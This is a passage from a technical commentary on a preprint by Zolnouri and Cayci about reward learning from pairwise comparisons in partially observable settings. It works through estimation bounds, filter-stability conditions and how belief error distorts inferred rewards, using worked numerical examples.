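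They then tested the descriptive claim on people, using priming to change what participants believed about the agent's abilities. The participants' preferences changed by a statistically significant amount. This is evidence against any model in which the recorded trajectories and a fixed reward determine the choice probabilities, including Zolnouri and Cayci's, where the feature difference is the only input. The size of the resulting error in $\mu^\star$ would depend on how strongly the belief affects the labels and whether it favours particular features. Since a simple intervention can shift these beliefs, whoever collects the labels can reduce the problem by giving every labeller the same accurate description of what the agent can do.

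## The guarantee when trajectory features are known exactly

Suppose the person judges trajectories as Zolnouri and Cayci assume, and the learner can compute every feature difference $\phi_i$, the input to the logistic regression, without error. The differences are exact when the recording includes the states and the labels depend on them, or when the learner runs the filter with the true model.

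Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee for this problem, and Zolnouri and Cayci take its rate as the fully observed benchmark for their own result. Let $B_r$ be the largest possible length of the feature vector at a single step, and let $\hat\mu$ be the weight vector of length at most $r_\mu$ that makes the labels most probable. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$
\|\hat\mu-\mu^\star\|_{\Sigma+\zeta I}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\rho^2 N}+\zeta r_\mu^2}\,,
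$$

where $C$ is a constant that the proof does not specify. Three other quantities need explaining: the matrix $\Sigma$, which determines how the error is measured, the curvature constant $\rho$, and the ridge term $\zeta$. If $\zeta$ is small, the error is of order $\sqrt{d/N}/\rho$.

### An error measured in log-odds

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the empirical covariance of the feature differences, and the *covariance-weighted norm* of an error $\Delta=\hat\mu-\mu^\star$ is built from it:

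$$
\Sigma=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\phi_i\phi_i^\top,\qquad
\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2=\Delta^\top\Sigma\,\Delta=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N(\phi_i^\top\Delta)^2 .
$$

The term $\phi_i^\top\Delta$ is the error in the predicted log-odds for comparison $i$, so the norm is the root-mean-square of this error over the pairs that the person compared. If the delivery robot's trajectories hardly differ in battery use, even a large error in its reward weight adds little to the norm.

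This is the natural measure because the labels depend on $\mu^\star$ only through $\phi_i^\top\mu^\star$. Bounding the ordinary distance also requires the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ of $\Sigma$ to be positive. The ordinary distance is then at most $\|\Delta\|_\Sigma/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$. This bound can be very large if the features barely vary in some direction.

### Curvature against noise

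The proof compares how sharply the likelihood bends around its peak with how far random labels can move that peak. Let $L(\mu)$ be the average negative log-likelihood of the labels. Its second derivative is

$$
\nabla^2L(\mu)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma'(\phi_i^\top\mu)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top,\qquad \sigma'(z)=\frac{1}{2+e^{z}+e^{-z}} .
$$

The slope $\sigma'$ is largest at zero, where it equals 0.25, and falls as the log-odds grow in either direction. A trajectory's summed features have length at most $TB_r$, so a feature difference has length at most $2TB_r$, and no allowed weight vector can give log-odds beyond $\pm2x$, where $x=TB_rr_\mu$. The slope is therefore never below

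$$
\rho=\frac{1}{2+e^{2x}+e^{-2x}} ,
$$

and the second derivative is at least $\rho\,\Sigma$. Moving from $\mu^\star$ to $\mu^\star+\Delta$ then raises $L$ by at least $\tfrac{\rho}{2}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2$ beyond what its gradient at $\mu^\star$ predicts. Along a direction in which no comparison varies, this lower limit is zero.

The estimate $\hat\mu$ minimises $L$, so $L(\hat\mu)\le L(\mu^\star)$. Combining this with the curvature gives

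$$
\frac{\rho}{2}\|\Delta\|_\Sigma^2\;\le\;-\nabla L(\mu^\star)^\top\Delta\;\le\;\|\nabla L(\mu^\star)\|_{(\Sigma+\zeta I)^{-1}}\;\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma+\zeta I}.
$$

The learner can thus be far from the truth only if the gradient at the truth is large. That gradient is an average of label noise:

$$
\nabla L(\mu^\star)=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(y_i-\sigma(\phi_i^\top\mu^\star)\big)\phi_i .
$$

Each bracket has mean zero because the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of $y_i=1$ exactly. This step fails when the learner has only perturbed features.

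The inverse matrix in the gradient's norm removes the scale of the features. A direction along which the pairs differ a lot produces more noise in the gradient, and the norm divides by that same variation. A label's variance is at most 1/4, so the expected squared norm of the gradient is at most

$$
\frac{1}{4N}\operatorname{tr}\big(\Sigma(\Sigma+\zeta I)^{-1}\big)\le\frac{d}{4N}.
$$

Each of the $d$ directions contributes at most $1/(4N)$, however large its features are. Zhu and colleagues use a tail inequality for quadratic forms to show that the squared norm is at most a constant times $(d+\log(1/\delta))/N$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

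Finally, both $\hat\mu$ and $\mu^\star$ lie in a ball of radius $r_\mu$, so adding the ridge term to the norm adds at most $4\zeta r_\mu^2$ to the squared error. Solving the resulting quadratic inequality gives

$$
\|\Delta\|_{\Sigma+\zeta I}\le\frac2\rho\,\|\nabla L(\mu^\star)\|_{(\Sigma+\zeta I)^{-1}}+2r_\mu\sqrt\zeta ,
$$

and inserting the bound on the gradient completes the proof.

Zolnouri and Cayci control the same gradient with a *self-normalised* bound, so called because it measures a sum of noisy vectors in a norm built from those vectors. It costs a logarithmic factor, but its constants are explicit. With the belief error in their theorem set to zero, its free factor $c_\zeta$ can be as large as one likes, and in the limit the theorem becomes

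$$
\|\hat\mu-\mu^\star\|_{\Sigma+\zeta I}\le\frac{2}{\rho\sqrt N}\sqrt{d\log\Big(1+\frac{4T^2B_r^2}{\zeta d}\Big)+2\log\frac1\delta}+2r_\mu\sqrt\zeta .
$$

Explicit constants let us check whether the bound is vacuous, which neither paper does for exact features. Our example has ten features, $TB_r=r_\mu=1$ and a 5 per cent chance of failure. If the comparisons cover all ten directions as evenly and as strongly as possible, $\Sigma$ is $0.4$ times the identity. With 10,000 comparisons and $\zeta=0.02$, the bound is 1.43, which is vacuous because any two weight vectors in the ball are within 1.30 of each other in this norm. With 100,000 comparisons and $\zeta=0.002$, the bound falls to 0.55, while any two vectors in the ball are within 1.27 of each other. These figures assume the favourable case $x=1$.

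The proof also relies on a linear reward. Zhu and colleagues extend it to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the bound then contains terms that depend on how curved the reward is in its parameters and do not shrink as $N$ grows. They leave removing these terms as an open problem.

### Directions that comparisons leave open

If no comparison varies along a direction $v$, then $\phi_i^\top v=0$ for every $i$. For any number $c$, the weights $\mu^\star$ and $\mu^\star+cv$ then give every label the same probability, so the likelihood is flat along $v$ and no method can choose between them from the labels. The matrix $\Sigma$ also has no inverse.

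The ridge term makes the algebra work but does not supply the missing information. It appears only in the norm and the bound, because the estimator limits the length of $\mu$ and has no ridge penalty. Along $v$ the norm is $\sqrt\zeta$ times the ordinary error, so dividing the bound by $\sqrt\zeta$ shows only that this error is at most $2r_\mu$ plus a positive amount. The learner already knew from the size of the ball that the error was at most $2r_\mu$. Zhu and colleagues allow $\zeta=0$ if $\Sigma$ is invertible. Otherwise they suggest $\zeta=(d+\log(1/\delta))/(r_\mu^2\rho^2N)$, which makes the two terms under the square root in their bound equal.

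Coverage is easiest to picture when each of $d$ items has its own score and no other features. The comparisons then form a graph, with a point for each item and a line between any two that someone has compared. If the graph is connected, the scores are determined up to a common additive constant, which a convention such as "the scores sum to zero" fixes. If it splits into two pieces, the data don't relate the scores in one piece to those in the other. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) show in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the best achievable error depends on the eigenvalues of this graph's Laplacian matrix, and they use the result to advise on which pairs to compare.

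A direction with very little coverage is more dangerous than one with none, because the learner has an estimate for it and may trust it. Zhu and colleagues construct a choice between four actions with true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. All but one of the comparisons are between the first two actions, and these determine the second weight. The remaining comparison, between the second and third actions, is the only evidence about the first weight, whose true value is −1. The person gives the less likely answer in that comparison with probability 0.27. When that happens, the most probable value of the first weight is about 1.4, at the edge of the allowed set, and the learner picks one of the two worst actions.

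More comparisons of the first pair do not help. Zhu and colleagues show that the expected loss of reward from following the estimate is at least 0.1 for any $N$. Yet the covariance-weighted error shrinks, because the badly estimated direction appears in only one pair out of $N$. With 500 comparisons, an error of 2.4 in the first weight adds only about 0.11 to the norm. In their simulations, with between 10 and 500 comparisons and 100 repetitions at each size, the estimate converged in this norm but still produced a poor policy. A small error in the guarantee's norm therefore means that the estimate predicts accurately for pairs like those in the data, but the estimated reward can still be seriously wrong elsewhere. Their remedy is to choose a policy pessimistically, penalising poorly covered actions.

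### When choices are nearly certain

The curvature constant depends only on $x$, the largest total reward that any allowed weights could give a trajectory. The required number of comparisons is proportional to $1/\rho^2$ if the other quantities in the first term of the bound stay fixed.

| $x$ | Most lopsided choice probability, $\sigma(2x)$ | $\rho$ | Comparisons needed, relative to $x=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
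| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.0177 | 35 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.00247 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 5.3 million |

Near-certain choices contain little information about the size of a reward difference. A person whose log-odds of choosing the preferred trajectory are 8 picks the other one about once in 3,000 comparisons, and a person whose log-odds are 10 does so about once in 22,000. A few hundred labels would very probably look identical in the two cases.

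Long trajectories make this worse because $x$ is proportional to $T$. If the reward at each step can be as large as 0.1 in absolute value, a trajectory of 10 steps has $x=1$ and one of 50 steps has $x=5$. Longer trajectories also produce larger feature differences, which make $\Sigma$ larger and help to estimate the weights, but that gain is at most proportional to $T$ while $1/\rho$ grows exponentially. Dividing all features by $T$ doesn't help, because the weights then have to be $T$ times larger to describe the same person, and $x$ stays the same. $x$ stays bounded only if the person's total reward differences stay bounded, which is an assumption about the person.

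The formula for $\rho$ printed with Zhu and colleagues' result on trajectories omits the growing exponential $e^{2x}$. Without this term, $\rho$ would never fall below one third, and the difficulty caused by small $\rho$ would disappear. Zhu and colleagues include the term in their proof, and Zolnouri and Cayci also include it.

### Lower bounds and the dependence on $\rho$

The factor $\sqrt{d/N}$ cannot be improved in general. If the covariance-weighted distance between two weight vectors is small compared with $1/\sqrt N$, they predict nearly the same labels, and no method can reliably tell which one produced the data. Extending this argument over $d$ directions gives an error of order $\sqrt{d/N}$. Shah and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds when every item has its own score, and Zhu and colleagues point to the same argument for general features.

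Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound on lost reward. Let $\Lambda$ limit how poorly the comparisons cover the features of the best actions. For single-step problems with more than six features and enough comparisons, every method loses at least a constant times $\Lambda\sqrt{d/N}$ on some problem. Their pessimistic policy achieves this rate. However, the lower bound does not show that the error must grow as $1/\rho$, because the problems in the proof have features and weights of length at most 1, so $x$ never exceeds 1 and $\rho$ never falls below 0.105.

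The factor $1/\rho$ seems too pessimistic for large datasets. The proof treats every label as if it could be as noisy as a coin toss. But a label's variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the choice, and this equals $\sigma'$ at the same log-odds. Pairs that add little curvature therefore also add little noise. Zhu and colleagues' large-sample theorem accounts for this. Applied to pairs, it gives a typical error of at most about $\sqrt{d/(\rho N)}$ when the comparisons cover every direction and $\mu^\star$ lies inside the ball. The factor is then $1/\sqrt\rho$ instead of $1/\rho$, which at $x=5$ is 148 instead of 22,000. The theorem does not specify how large $N$ must be, so this is not a finite-sample guarantee.

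For the machine with the unreliable alarm, the worst case is far from the typical one. Suppose a technician records the machine's condition for 50 steps, the person's weight on a fault is −1, and the learner knows only that the weight is at most 1 in absolute value. Then $x=50$ and $\rho$ is about $4\times10^{-44}$, so the finite-sample bound is vacuous for any dataset anyone could collect. But two independent trajectories of this machine usually differ by only a few faulty steps (the standard deviation is about 6), and many pairs are close enough that the person's choice is uncertain. A normal approximation, which is not in either paper, gives a standard error of about 0.1 for the weight estimated from 500 comparisons.

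*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) studies learners that collect comparisons as they go. The guarantees of the earlier algorithms it examines grow exponentially with the reward scale $R_{\max}$, which previous work had conjectured was unavoidable. The paper attributes this growth to the algorithms themselves and not just to loose analysis. Its own algorithm, SE-POPO, avoids the exponential dependence by changing how the learner explores.

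That result does not improve the bound for a fixed dataset. A learner that chooses its own pairs can look for ones where the person is undecided and $\sigma'$ is close to 0.25, but a learner with a fixed dataset has to use the pairs it was given. If nearly all of them have log-odds close to $\pm2x$, the large-sample error is about $\sqrt{d/(\rho N)}$, which grows exponentially with $x$ even though every feature is exact.

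## How model error becomes belief error

When the learner has to compute its beliefs with an estimated model, its features are rarely exact. Zolnouri and Cayci bound the resulting belief error in their Theorem 4.1. The bound holds only if the influence of the environment's past fades quickly enough, and even then it can be far larger than the actual error.

### Errors that fade and errors that return

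A filter can go wrong because it starts from the wrong belief or because it uses the wrong model. Take the machine with the unreliable alarm, which switches condition with probability 0.4 and whose alarm is right 70 per cent of the time. One learner has the true model but starts out 90 per cent sure of a fault, when the correct figure is 50. Another starts correctly but has learned that the alarm is right 80 per cent of the time. The table gives their beliefs in a fault when the alarm rings at every step. (None of the machine calculations in this section is in the preprint.)

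| | Start | One alarm | Two alarms | Three alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | 0.500 | 0.700 | 0.733 | 0.738 |
| Wrong starting belief | 0.900 | 0.763 | 0.742 | 0.739 |
| Wrong alarm accuracy | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.836 | 0.840 |

The first learner's error falls from 0.4 to 0.002 in three steps, because the machine's switching makes the starting condition irrelevant. The second learner's error stays at about 0.10 because, although its old errors also fade, it misreads each new alarm in the same way.

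Let $e_t$ be the expected belief error at step $t$. If each step multiplies the old error by at most $\alpha$ and adds at most $c$, then

$$
e_{t+1}\le \alpha e_t + c \quad\Rightarrow\quad e_t \le \alpha^t e_0 + \frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\,c .
$$

A wrong starting belief contributes only the first term, which vanishes if $\alpha<1$. A wrong model contributes the second term, which levels off at $c/(1-\alpha)$. The hard part is showing that $\alpha<1$.

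### Why a reading can enlarge an error

Each filter step forecasts the next state and then applies Bayes' rule to the new observation. The forecast never increases the distance between two beliefs, but applying Bayes' rule can increase it.

Suppose two learners forecast a fault with probabilities 0.95 and 0.90, and the alarm then stays quiet. Their beliefs fall to 0.891 and 0.794, so the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.097. Bayes' rule multiplies both learners' odds by the same factor, which leaves the ratio between them unchanged. But the same ratio of odds means a larger difference in probability near one half than near 0 or 1, and the alarm's surprising silence has moved both beliefs towards one half.

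Surprising readings are rare if the forecasts are good. If 0.95 is the correct forecast, the average gap after a reading is 0.047, slightly smaller than before. But the average gap can grow in other cases. McDonald and Yüksel (2019), in *Exponential Filter Stability via Dobrushin's Coefficient*, give an example with three states and three possible observations where two beliefs start 0.15 apart in total variation and end up 0.186 apart on average. A proof of stability therefore has to show that the forecasts shrink errors by more than the readings enlarge them.

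### The mixing coefficients

Dobrushin's coefficient measures how much the forecast shrinks errors. For two states and the same action, add up the overlap between their next-state distributions, and then take the worst case:

$$
\kappa_P=\inf_{\theta}\,\inf_{s,s',a}\sum_{x}\min\{P_\theta(x\mid s,a),\,P_\theta(x\mid s',a)\}.
$$

The coefficient $\kappa_P$ is 1 if the next state does not depend on the present one, and 0 if, under some action, two states have no possible next state in common. Each forecast multiplies the distance between two beliefs by at most $1-\kappa_P$. The coefficient $\kappa_\Phi$ similarly measures the overlap between observation distributions. It is 1 for a useless sensor and 0 for one that separates some pair of states perfectly. Both coefficients are worst-case values over all the models the theorem allows, including the learned model and the true one.

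For the machine, the next-state distributions are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), so $\kappa_P=0.8$. The alarm's two distributions overlap by 0.6 if it is right 70 per cent of the time and by 0.4 if it is right 80 per cent of the time, so $\kappa_\Phi=0.4$ when both models are allowed.

### One step of the filter in three parts

Let $\eta_P$ be the largest total-variation distance between a learned next-state distribution and the true one, and let $\eta_\Phi$ be the corresponding distance for observation distributions. Zolnouri and Cayci change the learned belief update into the true one in three steps and bound the change from each step.

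They first replace the learned observation model with the true one while keeping the learned forecast. If the observation were drawn from that forecast, the belief would change by at most $2\eta_\Phi$ on average. The new observation model changes both the weight on each state and the total by which Bayes' rule divides, and each contributes up to $\eta_\Phi$. The real observation comes from the true forecast, however. Correcting for this adds at most the distance between the observation distributions that the two forecasts imply, which is

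$$
(1-\kappa_\Phi)\big[(1-\kappa_P)\,e_t+\eta_P\big].
$$

Next they replace the learned transition model, which changes the forecast by at most $\eta_P$. By a lemma of McDonald and Yüksel, updating on the observation with Bayes' rule multiplies the distance between two forecasts by at most $2-\kappa_\Phi$ on average. The weights on the states contribute 1 to this factor, and the divisor contributes the remaining $1-\kappa_\Phi$. This replacement needs a similar correction for the source of the observation.

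We replace the old belief last. The forecast shrinks its error by the factor $1-\kappa_P$, and the reading enlarges it by a factor of at most $2-\kappa_\Phi$.

| Replacement | New error | Factor on the old error |
|---|---|---|
| Observation model | $2\eta_\Phi+(1-\kappa_\Phi)\eta_P$ | $(1-\kappa_P)(1-\kappa_\Phi)$ |
| Transition model | $(2-\kappa_\Phi)\eta_P$ | $(1-\kappa_P)(1-\kappa_\Phi)$ |
| Old belief | none | $(1-\kappa_P)(2-\kappa_\Phi)$ |
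| Total | $2\eta_\Phi+(3-2\kappa_\Phi)\eta_P$ | $\alpha=(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)$ |

The theorem states the new error in terms of the model's parameters. It assumes a log-linear model, in which each probability is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of known features, with weights $\theta$ for transitions and $w$ for observations. If the feature vectors have length at most $B$, then $\eta_P\le \tfrac B2\|\theta-\theta^\star\|$ and $\eta_\Phi\le\tfrac B2\|w-w^\star\|$. Both filters start from the same known distribution and read the same record, so $e_0=0$. If $\alpha<1$, then for every $t$

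$$
e_t\le\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\,c_b,\qquad c_b=B\Big(\|w-w^\star\|+\frac{3-2\kappa_\Phi}{2}\,\|\theta-\theta^\star\|\Big).
$$

The average is over observations from the true model, with the actions fixed.

### The bound in numbers

Zolnouri and Cayci illustrate the condition with a four-state model in which $\kappa_P=0.71$ and $\kappa_\Phi=0.32$, so $\alpha=0.29\times3.04=0.88$. Over a long trajectory, the error added at each step can build up to $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its size, or about 8.4 times with the unrounded $\alpha$. If the learned observation distributions are off by at most 0.01 and the transitions are exact, each step adds at most $2\eta_\Phi=0.02$, and the belief error is at most 0.17.

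The example satisfies the condition only narrowly. Its coefficients are for one model, but the theorem requires the worst-case coefficients over a neighbourhood of models. If the observation coefficient stays at 0.32, the condition fails if any model in that neighbourhood has a $\kappa_P$ of 0.67 instead of 0.71.

For the machine, with learned and true accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7, $\alpha$ is $0.2\times2.8=0.56$. The term $c_b$ is at least $2\eta_\Phi=0.2$, so the long-run bound is at least $0.2/0.44=0.45$. If the observation model's only weight is the log-odds that the alarm is right, the bound is 0.61.

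The actual average error is 0.100 after one reading and 0.098 after two, and it stays close to that, so the bound is more than four times too large. The bound is also vacuous. Once readings begin, the true belief in a fault always lies between 0.26 and 0.74, so a learner that ignored the alarm and always reported 0.5 would be off by at most 0.24.

### A weaker condition is enough

For a wrong starting belief and a correct model, only the last replacement matters. McDonald and Yüksel accordingly prove that the error fades exponentially if

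$$
\alpha_0=(1-\kappa_P)(2-\kappa_\Phi)<1 .
$$

This holds for any sensor when $\kappa_P > 0.5$, whereas Zolnouri and Cayci's condition holds for any sensor only when $\kappa_P \ge 0.75$. They attribute the stronger requirement to the new model error at every step.

A different order of replacements avoids it. The argument is not in the preprint, but it uses the same two ingredients. Begin with the true update and replace the observation model while keeping the true forecast. The observation really does come from that forecast, so the change is at most $2\eta_\Phi$ and needs no correction. Then replace the true forecast with the learned one, under the learned observation model. McDonald and Yüksel's lemma would apply directly if the observation came from the learned observation model, and correcting for the difference costs at most $\eta_\Phi$. Altogether,

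$$
e_{t+1}\le\alpha_0\,e_t+3\eta_\Phi+(2-\kappa_\Phi)\,\eta_P .
$$

So the condition for a wrong starting belief also bounds the effect of a wrong model, but with a factor of 3 instead of 2 on the observation error. In the four-state example, $\alpha_0$ is 0.49, and the long-run bound falls from $16.9\,\eta_\Phi+19.9\,\eta_P$ to $5.9\,\eta_\Phi+3.3\,\eta_P$. For the machine, the bound hardly changes (0.44 instead of 0.45), because $\alpha$ was already small and the larger factor cancels most of the gain.

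### Where the conditions fail

The next table shows the coefficients calculated from the true model alone, for different values of the machine's switching probability and the alarm's accuracy. Adding a learned model can only make them worse.

| Switching probability | Alarm accuracy | $\kappa_P$ | $\kappa_\Phi$ | $\alpha$ | $\alpha_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
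| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 1.76 | 1.12 |

The last row describes a fault that tends to persist, such as a cracked bearing, and both conditions fail there. With this switching probability, $\alpha$ is below 1 only if the alarm is right less than 54 per cent of the time, which would make the alarm almost useless.

At a switching probability of 0.3, the theorem covers an alarm that is right 70 per cent of the time but not one that is right 99 per cent of the time, even though the more accurate alarm nearly reveals the state. If the learner estimates that alarm's accuracy at 98 per cent, its average belief error is about 0.01 after one or two readings. The error does not grow sharply for the persistent fault either. With a learned accuracy of 0.8 and a true accuracy of 0.7, the average error is 0.10 after one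 reading and 0.07 after two or three.

These cases show that the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as both pairs of authors acknowledge. McDonald and Yüksel explain that their condition favors poor sensors because of a step in their proof. To compare two updated beliefs, they add the size of the change in the weights to the size of the change in the divisor. This ignores any cancellation between the two changes, which is exact with a perfect sensor because both learners then know the state. They also explain that a filter can recover from an error either because the influence of the environment's past state fades or because the observations reveal its current state. Their condition relies on the first mechanism and requires only that the observations do not interfere with it.

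Taking the worst case over states and actions also makes the conditions hard to meet. In the four-cell corridor described earlier, robots at opposite ends cannot reach the same cell in one move, so $\kappa_P$ is 0 and neither condition can hold. The same is true of most navigation tasks. A log-linear model gives every transition some positive probability, but $\kappa_P$ would still be close to 0.

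A learner also cannot verify the condition directly, because it does not know the true model. Zolnouri and Cayci derive lower bounds on the coefficients from the size of the features and weights, and show that these bounds do not shrink to zero as the number of states grows. But the bounds are weak. With many states, they guarantee $\kappa_P\ge0.75$ only if no next state can be more than one-third more likely than another. Zolnouri and Cayci suggest calculating the coefficients from the actual transition and observation probabilities instead. In practice, a learner would have to use its estimates of these probabilities and allow a margin for their error.

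### Stability from informative observations

Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, build on the second mechanism. They call a POMDP $\gamma$-*observable* if, for any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$, the distance between the observation distributions they imply is at least $\gamma$ times the distance between the beliefs themselves. They place no restriction on the transitions. If a filter restarts from a uniform belief over $S$ states, they prove that after $t$ steps

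$$
\mathbb{E}\,\|b_t-b'_t\|_1\le(1-\gamma^4)^t\,S ,
$$

where the norm is twice the total-variation distance.

For an alarm with accuracy $p$ above one half, $\gamma=2p-1$, which equals $1-\kappa_\Phi$, so the two approaches rank alarms in opposite orders. With a 99 per cent alarm, the right-hand side falls below 0.1 in two steps, however rarely the machine switches. With a 70 per cent alarm, this takes 116 steps, which is of little use for a trajectory of 50 steps.

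Golowich and colleagues measure error in their proof by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. On average, Bayes' rule reduces this error by exactly the KL divergence between the two predicted observation distributions, so the average error never increases. Observability guarantees that the reduction is substantial when the beliefs are far apart. An error that grows in total variation may therefore be shrinking in KL divergence. KL divergence gives only a polynomial rate, so they need a second divergence to obtain an exponential rate.

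This result covers a wrong starting belief under a correct model, so it does not replace Theorem 4.1. Golowich and colleagues credit Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour with introducing the observability condition to study filters with misspecified parameters, a problem closer to the one here. The condition also requires at least as many possible observations as states. *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies* (2020) points out that weaker assumptions are enough for a filter to forget its starting belief if no explicit rate is needed.

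### An earlier bound for estimated models

Zolnouri and Cayci write that existing stability results mainly concern the starting belief. *Consistent estimation of the filtering and marginal smoothing distributions* (De Castro, Gassiat and Le Corff, 2015) also deals with recurring model error, in hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without actions. It bounds the error of a filter with estimated parameters in terms of the errors in the starting distribution, the transitions and the observation probabilities. The starting error fades geometrically, while the transition and observation errors recur at each step.

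De Castro and colleagues assume that the process starts in its long-run distribution and that the smallest transition probability, $\delta_{\min}$, is positive. Every log-linear model with finite weights satisfies the assumption on $\delta_{\min}$. For such models without actions, the belief error therefore stays bounded even when $\alpha$ exceeds 1, and whether $\alpha$ is below 1 affects only the size of the bound. It seems plausible that the result extends to models with actions if the same minimum holds for every action, but they do not prove this.

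The bound's weakness is that its constants grow rapidly as $\delta_{\min}$ shrinks. The long-run bound is about 95 for the persistent fault with a learned accuracy of 0.8 instead of 0.7, and about 2 for the original machine. Neither value is informative, because a total-variation distance cannot exceed 1.

However, their bound also holds for every sequence of observations, not just on average. Zolnouri and Cayci need a similar guarantee because the reward estimate depends on the particular trajectories that the person compared.

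### From an average to every trajectory

A small expected error at each step still allows a few trajectories with large errors. Corollary 4.7 of Zolnouri and Cayci therefore bounds the time-average of the belief error along a single trajectory. With probability at least $1-\delta_b$, it is at most

$$
\epsilon_b=\frac{2c_b}{1-\alpha}+\frac{2}{1-\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{2c_b\log(1/\delta_b)}{T}}+\frac{\log(1/\delta_b)}{T(1-\alpha)}\Big(\frac43+\frac{2\alpha}{1-\alpha}\Big).
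$$

The proof uses a martingale argument. Given the history, the error at the next step equals its expected value plus a random deviation with mean zero. The one-step inequality bounds the expected value, and the deviations tend to cancel over a long trajectory. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean, so the deviations are small when the expected errors are small, which is why $c_b$ appears under the square root.

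The first term is twice the long-run bound on the expected error, and longer trajectories do not reduce it. The second shrinks as the model improves or the trajectory lengthens. The third depends on $T$ but not on the model's accuracy.

The bound must hold for all $2N$ trajectories at once, so Zolnouri and Cayci divide the permitted chance of failure among them, which replaces $\log(1/\delta_b)$ with $\log(2N/\delta_b)$. The third term is then of order $\log(N)/T$, so for a fixed trajectory length the bound on belief error increases slowly with the number of comparisons.

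This remainder persists even if the learned model is perfect and the true belief error is zero. With 500 comparisons, trajectories of 50 steps and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the third term alone is 1.03 for the machine, even if the true model is the only one allowed and $\alpha$ is 0.44. In the four-state example it is 27, and trajectories would need more than about 1,360 steps to bring it below 1. The remainder comes from the proof method, which allows for surprises of size 1 however accurate the model is.

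A bound that holds for every observation sequence avoids this problem. Suppose the learner estimates the alarm's accuracy as 0.71 when it is 0.70. De Castro and colleagues' bound limits the belief error for the machine to about 0.20 at every step of every trajectory, however many comparisons there are, and this limit falls to zero as the learned accuracy approaches the true one. Corollary 4.7 gives about 1.5 for the same case with 500 comparisons of 50 steps. For the persistent fault, the same estimation error makes De Castro and colleagues' bound 9.5, so the advantage disappears.

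Zolnouri and Cayci also include a synthetic experiment on filtering stability. Such a test measures average behaviour in the chosen environments, so it can show how loose the bound is there but cannot extend the guarantee to environments where $\alpha$ is 1 or more.

The corollary covers only beliefs that the filter computes from a learned model, but the reward analysis applies to any beliefs with a bound on their time-average error. Zolnouri and Cayci note that a network trained to map histories directly to beliefs could therefore replace the filter, provided that it had its own such bound to use in place of $\epsilon_b$.

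### Neural-network models

Log-linear models need features chosen in advance. Zolnouri and Cayci extend the theorem in Corollary 4.6 to models in which two-layer neural networks compute the scores behind the transition and observation probabilities. Let $W_p$ and $W_\Phi$ be the weights of the two networks, $m$ their width, and $\kappa_P$, $\kappa_\Phi$ and $\alpha$ the corresponding coefficients for the neural models. If $\alpha<1$, the bound has the same form as before, with

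$$
c_b^{\mathrm{NN}}=B\|W_\Phi-W_\Phi^\star\|+2\varepsilon_\Phi+(3-2\kappa_\Phi)\Big(\tfrac B2\|W_p-W_p^\star\|+\varepsilon_p\Big),
$$

where $B$ now limits the size of the network's gradients at its random starting weights.

The extension works because in the *lazy training* regime, where a very wide network's weights stay close to their starting values, the network behaves almost like a linear model with those gradients as its features. The terms $\varepsilon_p$ and $\varepsilon_\Phi$ measure the departure from linearity and shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt m$, so reducing them tenfold requires a network about a hundred times wider.

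The linear approximation holds only with high probability over the random starting weights, which adds another chance of failure. Some network in the lazy neighbourhood must also represent the true environment exactly, so the random starting point must already be close to a correct model. The approximation terms remain in the bound even if the learned weights equal the true ones and the two filters agree exactly. In a model with the four-state example's coefficients, the filter bound would multiply all of $c_b^{\mathrm{NN}}$, including these terms, by 8.4.

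## How belief error becomes reward error

The machine with the unreliable alarm shows how a wrong model distorts the inferred reward. Suppose the person's true weight on a faulty step is −2. The alarm is right 70 per cent of the time, but the learner's model puts its accuracy at 80 per cent. The person compares a trajectory with two alarms to one with two quiet readings. In Zolnouri and Cayci's indexing these trajectories have $T=3$, because the feature sum starts with the belief held before any reading, which cancels in the difference. (The machine's figures in this section are again not from the preprint.)

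| Beliefs used | Summed feature, two alarms | Summed feature, two quiet readings | Feature difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.433 | 0.567 | 0.865 |
| Learned | 1.636 | 0.364 | 1.272 |

The person's log-odds of preferring the two-alarm trajectory are $-2\times0.865=-1.73$, so they choose it about 15 per cent of the time. With unlimited comparisons, the learner estimates this rate exactly. But it uses a feature difference of 1.272, so it infers a weight of $-1.73/1.272=-1.36$. Independently drawn pairs of such trajectories give almost the same weight.

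The error of 0.64 does not depend on the number of labels. With 50 comparisons of this pair, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.31, and with 500 it is about 0.10. The larger dataset would therefore rule out the true weight with high confidence. The error can also change decisions. For example, a repair that lowers reward by 1.7 units and prevents one faulty step is worthwhile at a weight of −2 but not at −1.36.

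### A case of measurement error

Statisticians have long studied regressions whose inputs are measured badly. In the textbook case, which *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) sets out for linear regression, the analyst sees $\tilde X=X+U$, where $U$ is random noise unrelated to the true input $X$. The fitted slope then shrinks by the *attenuation factor*

$$
\lambda=\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_U^2}.
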